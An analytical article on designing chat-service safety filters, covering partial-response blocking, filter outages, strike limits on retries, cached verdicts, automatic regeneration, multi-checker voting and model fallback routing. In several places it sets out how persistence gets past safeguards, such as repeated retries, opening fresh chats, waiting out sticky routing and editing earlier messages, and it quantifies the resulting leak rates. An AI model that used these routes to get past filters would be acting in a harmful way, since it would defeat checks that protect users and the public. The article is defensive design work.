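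The application also needs to know which text has passed every check. In one of Microsoft's examples, a user requests song lyrics. The filter first reports that part of the response is safe for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, then blocks the same part as protected material. The `check_offset` value marks how far the filter has finished checking, and it does not advance after the first report. An application should check this value before letting users share or export the text.

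Checking in chunks can still let through the opening of a response that later becomes unsafe. Claude's classifiers can stop a response partway, leaving the text written so far. Anthropic tells developers to remove or rephrase the turn that triggered the refusal, or clear the history, before continuing the conversation.

If a filter flags a response partway through, the application should replace all of the response's visible text with a short notice. It should also delete the text from the saved conversation, shared copies, and the context it sends with the next message. If reviewers need the text, the service can keep a restricted copy where its privacy rules allow. None of this helps if the user has already read or copied the text, which is the main reason to check responses before displaying them.

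### Older siblings the user can still open

Many products let users page back through earlier responses, so the application should remove a flagged response from the pager as well as the main view. It should leave a placeholder so that a counter such as "2 of 3" still makes sense.

An older alternative response that passed its own check can normally stay when a newer one fails. For the most serious categories, the service could check the older response again at the lower threshold. Google may update its configurable filters when it releases a new model, so a response that passed before the release might fail after it.

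The filter may flag a response after the user has already continued the conversation from it. Later replies can then repeat the unsafe content, so the service should check them again or close that branch. The response may also remain in the model's context after it is removed from the screen. OpenAI's and Google's newer interfaces store responses by default and let an application continue from one by its identifier, so the application must stop using the identifiers of withdrawn responses.

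### When the filter fails

Azure OpenAI lets responses through unchecked when its filter is down or too slow, so an application that looks only for flags will treat them as safe. Missing filter details don't prove that a response went unchecked, because Microsoft may omit them when every candidate passes. An application can turn on detailed results and display a response only if they include a verdict on it.

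Occasional filter failures add modestly to the risk. If the filter fails on 1% of responses at random, the share of unsafe responses that get past it rises from 5% to about 6%, and the chance of a leak over 100 attempts rises from 9.5% to 11%. An outage is much worse. Every retry during it goes unchecked, so the chance of a leak over just ten attempts is 18%, the same as for a service without a filter.

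If the classifier fails, it is safer to hold the text and run the classifier on it again than to retry the whole request automatically, which would generate a new response and give the user an extra attempt. If the classifier stays unavailable, the application can withhold the response and report a technical fault, so that the user doesn't mistake the problem for a judgement on the message. It can also disable the retry button until the filter works again. A product with little potential for harm might reasonably show unchecked responses during an outage, but it should record them and check them before the user can page back to them.

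## Whether an earlier refusal should carry over

If a service keeps no record of earlier attempts, the twentieth retry is as likely to cause a leak as the first. A service that keeps a record can become stricter after a warning sign or stop offering retries for that message. This limits what someone can gain from repeated attempts, but it also turns some of the classifier's mistakes into lasting restrictions on people who asked for nothing harmful.

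### Refusals and flags as evidence

A service could act on the model's own refusals or on an output classifier's flags, but flags better predict what the next attempt will produce. In the Beta model described earlier, one correctly flagged response raises the estimated rate of unsafe drafts from 9% to 26%, while one refusal lowers it only to 7.4%.

A refusal suggests that a request may be harmful, but for borderline requests it also depends partly on chance, because the model may decline on one attempt and answer on the next. Suppose the model wrongly refuses a harmless medical question 30% of the time. If the first refusal is final, 30% of users who ask it never get an answer, compared with 2.7% who still have none after three attempts if they can retry freely.

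A plain refusal should therefore not close a message to further attempts. The calculations below count only flags.

### Stopping at the first flag

Suppose the service stops offering retries as soon as the output classifier flags a response. On each attempt there is a leak with probability a = pm. The classifier flags the response with probability b = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f, where f is its false-positive rate. Otherwise the user sees a harmless response and can try again. The chance of at least one leak is then

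P(leak within N attempts) = a / (a + b) × [1 − (1 − a − b)^N]

The part in square brackets is the chance that a leak or a flag occurs within N attempts. The fraction in front is the chance that the leak comes first.

With no false positives, a + b equals p, so the fraction is pm / p, which is m. However many times the user retries, the chance of a leak cannot exceed the classifier's miss rate, because the first unsafe response either leaks or is caught and closes the message. A lower p only increases the average number of attempts before that response appears.

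A more lenient service might close the message after k flags, or strikes. It then avoids a leak for certain only if the classifier catches each of the first k unsafe responses, so with no false positives the chance of a leak is at most

1 − (1 − m)^k

With a miss rate of 5%, this ceiling is 5% for one strike and 14.3% for three. The next table uses the earlier figures of 2% for p and 5% for m, and adds a false-positive rate of 0.1%. False positives lower the risk slightly because they close some messages before anything leaks.

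| Attempts | No memory | One strike | Three strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 4.2% | 8.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 4.8% | 14% |

Carrying over an earlier refusal makes almost no difference over ten attempts, because the filter has not yet flagged most messages by then. It matters when a user tries hundreds of times.

The calculation assumes that the classifier's misses are random. If they cluster on certain messages, the classifier flags almost nothing for those messages, so the strike rule rarely applies to the messages that let the most harmful content through.

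The rule also depends on users being unable to clear the record. Suppose a user can get a clean record, for example by opening a new chat, and each time continues until the first flag. Ten fresh starts raise the chance of a leak from 4.8% to about 39%. Each start lasts about 50 attempts on average, so the user gets about 500 attempts, and a service that keeps no record would also have about a 39% chance of a leak over 500 attempts. A strike rule that users can reset takes some effort to get around but does not make each attempt safer.

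### The cost to harmless requests

Harmless messages can also receive strikes. The next table shows how often different rules would close a message over ten attempts, first for an ordinary harmless message that the classifier wrongly flags 0.5% of the time, then for a borderline one that it flags 40% of the time. The last column shows the chance that someone who sends the borderline message reaches the limit without seeing any answer.

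| Strikes allowed | Ceiling on leaks (m = 5%) | Ordinary message closed | Borderline message closed | Borderline message closed with no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 4.9% | 99% | 40% |
| 2 | 9.8% | 0.1% | 95% | 16% |
| 3 | 14.3% | almost never | 83% | 6.4% |
| 5 | 22.6% | almost never | 37% | 1.0% |

A three-strikes limit has almost no effect on ordinary users. The pharmacist who asks about dangerous doses will probably lose the retry button within ten attempts, but has a 94% chance of getting at least one answer first. The service should leave that answer on the screen when it disables the button.

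Counting flags is a poor way to tell this pharmacist from someone looking for a leak. The unsafe message in the earlier table, with p at 2%, collects three flags in ten attempts only about 0.1% of the time, while the harmless borderline message does so 83% of the time. An operator who looked only at messages that quickly collected three flags could see mostly harmless questions on sensitive topics.

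Allowing more strikes reduces this problem but raises the maximum number of leaks. It is better to have a slower, more accurate classifier or a human reviewer check the message before the service closes it. The operator should also measure false positives on messages that people retry, because the average over all traffic will hide errors on borderline messages.

### Why a randomised filter loses to repetition

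Repetition also works against a classifier that can give different verdicts on the same text. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls this the Nag Factor, a term from research on children who keep asking for something until their parents give in. The paper studies image classifiers whose defences use random noise. The attacker submits the same image repeatedly, hoping for one wrong label, and needs to see only the label.

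Errors compound over repeated tries, as leaks do. A randomised classifier that labels an image correctly 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of being right on all of 100 tries. If the designer instead draws the random noise once and reuses it for every prediction, repeating the image gives the same result, so the chance of being right on all 100 tries is still 99% on average. But for a particular image the fixed noise may be unlucky, and then the classifier is wrong every time.

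Lucas and colleagues demonstrated the effect on randomised smoothing, a defence that adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and takes a majority vote. They ran 100,000 noisy copies of each test image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures, through the underlying classifier. They then shuffled the results into groups and counted each group's majority as one prediction to work out the chance of an error for each image. For comparison, they built a deterministic version by setting the same random seed before every prediction.

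At every group size tested, the randomised version's accuracy fell as the number of tries grew, dropping below that of the deterministic version, which stayed level. Larger groups give steadier votes, but even groups of 100, the size the method's designers used, did not close the gap.

#### What a fixed seed gives up

Some attackers search for a small change to the image that fools the classifier, and random noise might make that search harder. Lucas and colleagues tested this with attackers who had full access to the model. For randomised smoothing, fixing the noise made almost no difference once the vote used about five noisy copies of the image. The same was true of a second defence, where fixing the noise also made almost no difference. That defence adds noise and then nudges the image back towards what is typical according to the model.

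The exception was DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and then cleans it with a diffusion model, the kind of model used in image generators. DiffPure's robust accuracy, the share of images it still classified correctly under attack, fell from 88% to 67% when the noise was always the same. It was 83% with two noise patterns used in turn, and matched the original 88% with three.

Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of DiffPure's protection comes from the cleaning step, which involves no randomness. That seems right, but errors under attack still rose from 12% to 33%, which is a large increase to accept for resisting repetition. Rotating three fixed patterns looks like a good compromise. Someone who resubmits the same input can then get at most three different verdicts, and if each has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is 14.3%. Three strikes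 has the same ceiling because it also allows at most three verdicts.

Fixing the noise also removes randomised smoothing's mathematical guarantee that small changes to an image will not alter the verdict, because the proof relies on a fresh random sample of noise.

Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (2022), give little support for randomising a safety filter to make it harder to study. They attacked five published defences that rely on randomness, using standard methods that don't account for it, and succeeded at least 96% of the time against each. They also proved, in a simplified setting, that such a defence protects less as the classifier learns to give the same verdict despite the random changes. A safety filter should give stable verdicts, so it would lose whatever protection the randomness offered.

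Both studies used images, so we can't use DiffPure's loss of 21 points to estimate how much a text classifier would lose. But the argument about repetition is ordinary probability and applies to any filter that can give different verdicts on the same input.

### Fixed and cached verdicts

A chat service can get the benefit of a fixed seed by caching the input classifier's verdict with a fingerprint of the exact text and reusing that verdict when the same text is submitted again. This works even if the hardware rounds numbers slightly differently between runs.

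Suppose an input classifier has an independent 10% chance of missing an unsafe message each time it checks the message. If the service runs the classifier again on every retry, the message has a 65% chance of getting through at least once in ten tries. If the service caches the first verdict instead, the chance stays at 10%. Caching helps much less with an output classifier, because each attempt produces new text.

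If a cached verdict is wrong, every retry repeats the error. An unsafe message that passed the input classifier once will pass again, and a harmless message that was blocked will stay blocked, so the pharmacist who presses retry will see the same notice each time. The notice should explain that retrying won't help and offer a way to ask for a review. Since the service needs only one verdict per text, it is practical to run a slower, more accurate classifier when the first score is close to the threshold.

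### One message or similar messages

The narrowest kind of memory covers a single message. All responses to that message share one count of flags, as in the calculations above. The service should match only the user's message for this count, so that sending the same words again later in the conversation does not start a new one. A cached verdict should be reused only if the preceding conversation also matches. If the service moves a request to another model, the count should carry over.

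Different users should have separate counts, even for identical messages. If 1,000 people each ask the same harmless question once and the false-positive rate is 0.5%, the classifier has a 99% chance of flagging at least one response. A shared one-strike rule would then block the question for everyone.

Changing a comma defeats an exact match, so a service might also look for nearly identical messages. Researchers developed this idea for image classifiers, where attackers often submit many slightly altered copies of one picture. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) describes the usual design, in which the service reduces each query to a set of features and compares it with stored queries. If the new query is too similar to an old one, the service rejects it or bans the account.

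In an early version of *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) measured the average distance between a new image and the most similar earlier ones, and treated a small distance as a sign of attack. They set the threshold so that only 0.1% of ordinary training images, submitted in random order, would trigger it.

A chat service can't copy this rule directly, because a user who presses retry sends an identical message and has usually done nothing suspicious. Even with images, similar queries can be innocent. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* (2026) gives the example of stills from a security camera, which differ very little. In chat, similarity should only determine whether an earlier flag applies to a new message, so someone who sends twenty versions of a request to shorten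 the same paragraph has no flags to carry over.

Carrying a flag over to a reworded message takes more caution than carrying it over to an exact copy. Angell and colleagues showed, using paraphrases, that a small change in wording can greatly raise or lower the chance of an unsafe response. For a near match, a sensible approach is to lower the output classifier's threshold and let the user continue.

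The service also has to avoid causing the fresh-start problem itself by clearing its records too soon. According to *Blacklight* (2020), which proposes a competing image defence, Chen, Carlini and Wagner's detector resets after each query it catches because comparing queries takes a lot of computation. As a result, it caught only a small proportion of the queries in a persistent attack.

#### Matching by meaning across all users

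*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a much broader memory, which compares requests across a service's whole traffic without knowing who sent them. It is designed to detect people who split a harmful request into harmless-looking parts. One model learns to group parts that serve the same harmful aim, even when their wording differs greatly. A second model, which stays fixed, helps avoid treating people as attackers just because they ask about related topics.

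In a simulated stream of requests, TwinGate detected more than 76% of the harmful aims and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. That is a good result for a hard problem, but at a rate of 0.2%, a service with a million harmless requests a day would wrongly flag 2,000 of them. The test requests came from existing datasets and from models that split them up, so real traffic may give different results.

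A service usually doesn't need to match messages by meaning to handle plain regeneration, because it already tracks which responses belong to the same message. Matching by meaning could also apply one person's flag to someone else's question.

#### Reports from Google AI Studio

Some users believe that Google AI Studio, a website for trying out Google's models, already becomes stricter when a prompt is repeated. In the Google developer forum thread *Sensitivity of AI Studio filters to repeated prompts and regenerations*, one user reports that the filters block a prompt more readily after several regenerations or small edits. Another calls this "a known thing" and recommends larger changes of wording. A third, whom the first user addresses as part of the Gemini team, replies that attempts to reproduce the pattern have failed and asks for examples.

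The example that followed points to a different cause. The filter consistently blocked the user's long programming prompt, but the user found that it passed once a single introductory sentence was removed. A filter with no memory would do the same if that sentence triggered it, since it would block every version that contained the sentence. The claim that AI Studio remembers repeated prompts is therefore unconfirmed.

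To settle the question, someone would have to submit the same prompt from an account that had already sent it many times and from one that never had, enough times to rule out chance. Until then, the thread mainly shows how confusing an unexplained block is. If a service does become stricter after a flag, it should tell the user, who may otherwise waste time on small edits or conclude that the filter is broken.

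### Conversations and branches

Counting flags across the whole conversation covers edited messages without measuring how similar they are. If a user rewrites a request five times and the classifier flags a response to each version, the conversation has five flags, even though no message has more than one. A new branch should start with the count of the conversation it came from, since otherwise branching would reset the count.

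Anthropic's chat apps can restrict a whole conversation, although for a different purpose. In 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end a conversation when a user is persistently harmful or abusive. The company developed this ability mainly as part of its research on model welfare, which asks whether AI systems have interests that deserve protection, but says it also has some broader relevance to safeguards. Claude may end a conversation only as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect it have failed, or when the user asks.

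After Claude ends a conversation, the user can't send new messages in it, but can open a new chat immediately. The user can also edit or retry earlier messages, which creates new branches of the ended conversation. Anthropic allows this so that people don't lose long-running conversations that matter to them.

These rules still seem to be in place. Anthropic's post described them in late October 2026, and Infobae's *Anthropic prohíbe el maltrato a Claude* (2026) repeated them that month. But Infobae relies on the 2025 post, so its article is weak evidence of how the current product behaves.

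Infobae reported on a new rule, in force from 12 November 2026, that bans sustained and needless cruelty towards Anthropic's models. Claude's ability to end such conversations "will remain the primary enforcement mechanism", according to the policy text quoted in Geo News' *Anthropic's new policy allows Claude to end abusive conversations* (2026). Geo News also reports that the policy does not explicitly mention model welfare. The rule covers only extreme cases and exempts ordinary frustration, pushback and model testing, according to CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model*. It should therefore not affect someone who keeps regenerating an answer out of annoyance.

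This arrangement makes sense if the aim is to let the model leave an abusive exchange, because the exchange stops. It would be weak protection against repeated attempts at an unsafe answer, since the user can go back one message and continue. A designer who wants to achieve both aims could let users keep their work by branching from any point before the first flag, but carry the count of flags into the new branch.

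Anthropic instructs Claude not to end a conversation when the user may be at imminent risk of harming themselves or someone else, and this exception is worth copying in any strike rule. A person who repeatedly asks about overdoses may be in danger, and closing the conversation removes a chance to direct them to help.

### Accounts

Only a record attached to the account survives when the user opens a new chat. It is also the hardest kind to get right, because false positives build up over time. If someone sends 20 harmless messages a day and the classifier wrongly flags 0.5% of the responses, the account has a 58% chance of having at least three flags after 30 days.

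If the count returns to zero each day, the chance of three flags on any one day of that month falls to 0.4%. But each reset also gives a persistent user more attempts. With the unsafe message from the earlier table and three strikes a day, a user who keeps trying until the limit every day has a 77% chance of a leak after ten days. A service could keep flags longer in the few categories where one leak could do serious harm, and let flags in other categories expire quickly. It can store each flag's category and date without keeping the text.

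Anthropic's *Usage Policy* states that a block from its real-time safeguards does not by itself indicate a violation. If the company suspects a violation, it may warn the user, slow or limit their access, or suspend or close the account. A service that counts flags could likewise use them to decide which accounts to review, and restrict an account only after that review.

Account restrictions are already common. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025. The figure covers violations of several policies, including the rules on supported regions, so it does not show how many bans involved repeated attempts at the same request.

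An account record also fails when one person uses several accounts. Anthropic prohibits creating multiple accounts to avoid detection or get around its safeguards, but it can enforce this only if it can tell that the accounts belong to the same person. This is why Sun and colleagues designed TwinGate to work without user identities. For most services, counting flags by message and conversation is a better place to start, because it stops long runs of plain retries and the user loses at most one conversation to a mistaken flag.

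## When the service itself retries or switches models

A service can also regenerate a response without anyone pressing retry. When the output classifier flags a response, the service discards it, generates another, and shows the user only a response that passes. This keeps some users from being refused because of a mistaken flag or one bad draft. It also gives the classifier more chances to miss harmful content, even if the user asks only once.

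### An early filter that redrew until a response passed

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a system of this kind built at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. A language model read three sentences of a story and wrote the next one, and a classifier rejected any sentence in which a character seemed to be injured. The model kept writing new sentences until the classifier accepted one. After 100 rejections, the system returned an empty sentence.

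The researchers could make the classifier very strict because the system could nearly always try again. It rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences, yet readers rated the filtered stories almost as highly as unfiltered ones, and only 4 of 5,000 prompts used up all 100 attempts. On ordinary stories, the share of unsafe completions fell from about 2.4% to 0.003%. The 0.003% figure is very uncertain because it is based on only two sentences that the classifier missed.

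In use, every prompt gets an answer, even when the classifier rejects most drafts for it. A test with one draft per prompt has few accepted sentences from such prompts, so it can make the filter look too safe. In their calculation, Ziegler and colleagues therefore gave each test sentence a weight of one divided by its prompt's acceptance rate. If the classifier accepted one draft in 20 for a prompt, that prompt's sentence counted 20 times.

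The low failure rate applied only to ordinary stories. People who tried to describe injuries in ways the first classifier would miss found it easy. Training on their examples didn't stop them, but it made each new success take about twice as long.

### What redrawing selects for

About 98% of the drafts in Redwood's ordinary stories were safe, so the next draft was usually safe. When most drafts are unsafe, regenerating until one passes the classifier selects for unsafe text that it misses.

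The chance that one response passes is s = pm + (1 − p)(1 − f), where f is the classifier's false-positive rate. If the service makes up to N attempts and stops at the first response that passes, the chance of a leak is

P(leak within N attempts) = (pm / s) × [1 − (1 − s)^N]

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the same formula for the chance of submitting a correct answer when a system draws N answers and picks one that its checker accepts. The bracketed part is the chance that at least one response passes. The fraction is the share of passing responses that are unsafe, and extra attempts don't change it.

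The next table assumes a miss rate of 5% and no false positives.

| Unsafe-draft rate | One attempt, then refuse | One retry | Four retries | Unlimited retries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.6% | 4.8% |
| 90% | 4.5% | 8.3% | 17% | 31% |

In the last row, a single attempt produces a safe answer 10% of the time and a leak 4.5% of the time. The classifier flags the other 85.5%. If the service refuses at that point, the chance of a leak stays at 4.5%. If it retries until a response passes, every message eventually gets an answer, and 31% of those answers are unsafe. Under the one-strike rule in the previous section, the chance of a leak with the same classifier could never exceed 5%, because the first flag ended the attempts.

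Retries concentrate on the few messages that resemble the last row. Suppose that 990 of 1,000 messages produce an unsafe draft 2% of the time and the other ten do so 90% of the time. Of the answers that pass on the first attempt, 0.15% are unsafe, compared with 2.0% of those that pass on the second and 23% of those that pass on the third. By the third attempt, the service has answered nearly all the ordinary messages, so it is mostly regenerating responses to the ten dangerous ones.

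*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found the same pattern in programming. The systems it studied kept generating programs until one passed a set of basic tests, and a more thorough set then showed which accepted programs were wrong. The share of accepted programs that were wrong rose with the number of attempts, because the models solved the easy tasks early, leaving the hard ones for later attempts.

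They also asked how many attempts were worth making if computing power were free. When a wrong program did four times as much harm as a right one did good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they compared. When the harm was great enough, it was best not to try at all. The best limit varied widely between models, especially when mistakes did little harm, so an operator can't assume that five is right for its own system. But the reason for a limit also applies outside programming, because generating more answers doesn't make a checker better at spotting bad ones.

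### Using several checkers

To make unlimited redrawing safer, an operator has to lower the miss rate. In *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs* (current version 2026), Watts and Sokol try to do this with a vote. After the model writes a response, *n* language models check it independently. If at least *k* approve, the user sees it. Otherwise the model writes a new response and the checkers vote again.

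Let *g* be the chance that one checker approves a safe response, and *u* the chance that it approves an unsafe one. A safe response then passes with probability

G = Σᵢ₌ₖⁿ C(n, i) × gⁱ × (1 − g)^(n − i)

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose *i* checkers out of *n*. The formula for U, the chance that an unsafe response passes, is the same with *u* in place of *g*. The share of accepted responses that are unsafe is

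failure rate = pU / [pU + (1 − p)G]

If one check costs *c* times as much as writing one response, the average cost of an accepted response is

cost = (1 + nc) / [pU + (1 − p)G]

The numerator is the cost of one draft and its checks. Dividing it by the chance that a draft passes accounts for the drafts the service throws away.

These formulas treat all unsafe responses as equally easy to spot. Watts and Sokol also give a more cautious estimate, which needs more data. The operator collects a sample of M responses, has many checkers judge each one, and calculates the chance Pⱼ that response *j* would pass the vote. With bⱼ equal to 1 for an unsafe response and 0 for a safe one, the estimates become

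failure rate = Σ bⱼPⱼ / Σ Pⱼ

cost = (1 + nc) / [(1/M) × Σ Pⱼ]

An unsafe response that fools many checkers then counts for more, as it would in use.

#### The two experiments

Watts and Sokol tested the method on two tasks, each with six checkers. In the first, GPT-4o-mini solved a maths problem, and a scripted user then insisted on a wrong answer. In the second, a customer service bot running on GPT-3.5 had to keep a password secret from a user trying to trick it. Each test ran until the checkers had accepted 1,000 responses.

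| | Maths problem | Password |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate without checkers | 62% | 22% |
| Predicted by the simple formula | 15.5% | 2.2% |
| Predicted by the cautious estimate | 17.2% | 4.2% |
| Measured | 15.6% | 3.2% |

Both estimates were close, and the vote removed most of the failures. In the maths task, the model wrote 2,405 responses to get 1,000 accepted, and each accepted response cost 6.6 times as much as an unchecked one.

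The paper misstates the voting threshold as four approvals out of six. The simple formula produces the published predictions only if three are enough. In the 2024 version, which reports the same password experiment, Watts and Sokol regenerated a response after four disapprovals, so three approvals were enough. Requiring four approvals should lower the failure rate. For the maths problem, the simple formula then predicts a rate of 3.7%, at 8.8 times the cost of an unchecked response.

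#### Mistakes that checkers share

By the cautious estimate, adding checkers in the right proportion cuts the failure rate tenfold each time the cost rises by about 10 to 13 times the price of an unchecked response. Watts and Sokol extrapolate that a failure rate of one in a trillion would cost 109 times as much as an unchecked response in the maths task and 160 times as much in the password task. I would not rely on either figure, because they come from 100 responses to one prompt and 50 to another. Samples that small probably wouldn't include a rare unsafe response that most checkers approve.

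One such response could break the method if checkers approve it more often than any safe one, because a strict enough vote will then reject nearly everything else and select it. Watts and Sokol prove that if the response checkers are most likely to approve is safe, the operator can make the failure rate as low as they like by adding checkers. They acknowledge that nobody can fully guarantee this condition when a model can write so many different responses.

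Iyengar's results suggest that shared mistakes are common. Eight language models judged answers to MATH-500, a set of maths problems, and a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of them. Using the majority of nine verdicts instead of one raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the same change cut that share by a quarter.

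These judges checked maths and science, but safety checkers that all miss the same kinds of unsafe response would fail in the same way. An operator should therefore measure how often the whole vote misses real unsafe responses before adding more checkers.

### When to retry and when to refuse

In an undated support answer, Microsoft advises developers to retry when its filter blocks a response, since the problem may be specific to that response, and to limit the number of retries. This is sound advice for an ordinary product, but Microsoft leaves the developer to choose the limit.

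One more attempt produces a safe answer with probability (1 − p)(1 − f) and a leak with probability pm. It is worth making only if a leak does less harm than

(1 − p)(1 − f) / (pm)

useful answers do good. With the miss rate at 5% and no false positives, that is 980 useful answers when p is 2% and only 2.2 when p is 90%.

The value of p is unknown for a new message, but each flag raises the estimate. In the Beta model used earlier, p averages 26% after one correct flag, and the break-even point is 57 useful answers. After three flags, the average rises to 46% and the break-even point falls to 24.

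When the flagged content is mild, such as a joke that comes out cruder than the user wanted, a retry is easily worth it. When the request is for help with a biological weapon, the harm from one leak could far outweigh the benefit of 57 useful answers, so the service should refuse at the first flag or use a safer second model.

In the earlier example of 1,000 messages, the first retry delivers about 20 more answers and adds 0.4 leaks on average. All later retries combined deliver fewer than eight more answers and add 2.3 leaks. One automatic retry is therefore a reasonable default for mild categories, and a second needs a good reason. Without a cap, most retries will go to the messages that the service should refuse most readily.

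The service should not automatically retry when the model itself refuses, because retrying until the model stops refusing would undo any refusal that depends partly on chance. A user can still press retry after a mistaken refusal, and the service can count that attempt.

Automatic attempts belong in the same count, since one automatic retry can turn ten presses of the button into 20 responses.

### How Anthropic's fallback works

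Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* page, as of November 2026, describes sending the second attempt to a different model, called the fallback model. The safety classifiers on several Claude models, including Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, can trigger this switch.

When a classifier declines a request, the API usually reports a category. The categories are cyber harm, biological harm, help developing competing AI models, attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning, and a general category for other harms. If the developer has chosen the default fallback setting, which is still in beta, the API sends the same request to the model Anthropic recommends for that category.

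Some categories, such as attempts to extract the model's reasoning, have no recommended fallback, so the refusal stands. For reasoning extraction, Anthropic tells developers to change the prompt instead of retrying. Anthropic sets safeguards for each model and category according to what the model can do, so the same topic may lead to a fallback on one model and a refusal on another.

Developers can instead name up to three fallback models from a list that Anthropic permits. The API tries them in order and returns the last refusal if they all decline. Only a classifier's decision triggers the fallback, so the API doesn't switch models after an overload, a server error or a refusal written by the model itself. The response names the model that answered and lists every attempt, so the operator can count them reliably.

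Anthropic warns that sending a declined request back to the same model usually produces another refusal. It also recommends a separate retry limit for each request, because an AI agent and its helpers may receive several refusals while working on one user message. Separate limits keep the agent working but allow many attempts in total. If an agent makes ten requests and each can try four models, one user message can lead to 40 attempts. An operator concerned about leaks should also cap the total number of attempts per message.

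#### When the classifier stops a response partway

If the application is streaming, the text already on the screen stays there and the fallback model continues from it. If the application is waiting for the whole response, the API drops the unfinished text and the fallback model starts over.

Starting the answer afresh is safer than continuing a half-written one, because the text that the classifier stopped may steer the model towards finishing the same answer. For sensitive categories, an application could turn off streaming, or hold the text back until it is clear which model will finish the response.

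#### Later turns

After a fallback, the API records which model answered. Later requests in the conversation go straight to that model if they also allow fallbacks. Anthropic calls this sticky routing and says it avoids paying for attempts that the classifier would predictably decline again.

The record lasts about an hour and applies within one customer's organisation. It contains a fingerprint of the conversation so far and the name of the model, but not the messages. Anthropic describes the routing as best-effort and tells developers that the API may try the original model again at any time.

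Sticky routing is therefore a weak form of the memory described in the previous section. It keeps a flagged conversation away from the stronger model, but a user can get around it by waiting an hour. Editing an earlier message would presumably also change the fingerprint and clear the record. An operator who wants a flag to last has to store it separately. Anthropic's software development kit partly solves this, because it can keep a conversation on the fallback model for as long as the application saves the conversation's state.

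Anthropic's own apps leave more of the choice to the user. In June 2026, Constellation Research quoted the company as saying that the app stays on the fallback model for the rest of the conversation, but users can switch back at any time. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, users can also turn off automatic switching. If they do, a flagged request pauses the conversation, and the user can either edit the message and try again or send it unchanged to a less capable model. Anthropic gives users of Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 the same choice.

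### When a less capable model is an acceptable second attempt

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that flagged biology requests go to Opus 5 because it has less biology knowledge than Fable 5 and can't give a malicious user as much help. Biologists with legitimate questions still get an answer, though perhaps a worse one.

The argument is about how much harm a leak does, and the chance of a leak may not fall at all. Suppose both models have an unsafe-draft rate of 90% and the classifier misses 5% of unsafe responses from each. One fallback attempt then brings the chance of a leak to 8.3%, the same as retrying the first model, with 4.5 percentage points coming from the first model and 3.8 from the second. If a leak from the second model does a tenth of the harm, the total harm is equivalent to a 4.9% chance of a leak from the first model, only slightly worse than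 the 4.5% chance when the service refuses after one attempt.

Switching to a weaker model helps only if the harm depends on the model's ability. Designing a dangerous pathogen takes expertise that a weaker model may lack, but writing a threatening message or encouraging someone to hurt themselves takes little expertise, so a weaker model could do about as much damage. In those cases, the service should refuse or give a supportive reply. The fallback model must also be weaker in the flagged subject, whatever its general ranking.

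The fallback model needs adequate safeguards. In a statement quoted by Constellation Research, Anthropic describes Opus as having "strong safeguards of its own". An older model without them might produce unsafe drafts more often than the first model. An operator who picks a fallback only because it is cheap could easily overlook this.

The operator also has to measure the classifier's miss rate separately for each model. Iyengar compared 17 models on programming tasks and found that the share of their wrong programs that passed the basic tests ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna 7B, a small early model, to 31% for GPT-4o. In a test on maths problems, most of the 19 scoring models passed more wrong answers from a stronger model than from a weaker one. That difference disappeared when Iyengar adjusted the passing score for each model. A safety classifier may likewise need a different threshold for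 the fallback model.

The choice of fallback model can go out of date. In June 2026, Anthropic was sending blocked Fable 5 requests to Opus 4.8, and it later switched biology requests to the newer Opus 5. Each time the fallback changes, the operator should check that the new model is weak enough in the subject to make a second attempt safe.

OpenAI has used a similar arrangement. Its *Strengthening cyber resilience* says that the company may respond to apparently unsafe activity by blocking the output, sending the prompt to a safer or less capable model, or escalating the case. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes rerouting requests for GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, when an account had triggered safeguards. The company planned to replace most of these account-level checks with checks on individual requests, because its programme for trusted users would not suit everyone affected.

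An OpenAI help page covering GPT-5.6 describes a message telling users that their request needs additional safety checks and that they can retry with a faster, possibly less capable model. Recent account activity, as well as the request itself, may trigger the message. Because users choose whether to switch, the change of model is obvious to them.

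## Setting limits on regeneration

Even a service that checks every response and keeps a record of flags can let a harmful response through if a user keeps trying long enough, so the operator also has to decide how many attempts to allow. Many products already limit generation, but usually to save computing power, and those limits may do little for safety.

### Limits for capacity and limits for safety

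In March 2026, Character AI, an app for chatting with fictional characters, announced caps on "swipes", its name for regenerated responses. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that the company wanted to manage its infrastructure costs. The caps apply only to free users, who can spend the app's currency to continue after reaching them. A safety limit can't exempt paying users or let people buy more attempts, because an unsafe answer does just as much harm when the user has paid for it.

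The size of the cap is unclear. Some users repeated a figure of ten swipes, but others pointed out that nobody had confirmed it. No consumer chatbot company appears to publish a numerical safety cap on regenerations. Google's instructions for regenerating Gemini's responses, for example, include no maximum number of attempts.

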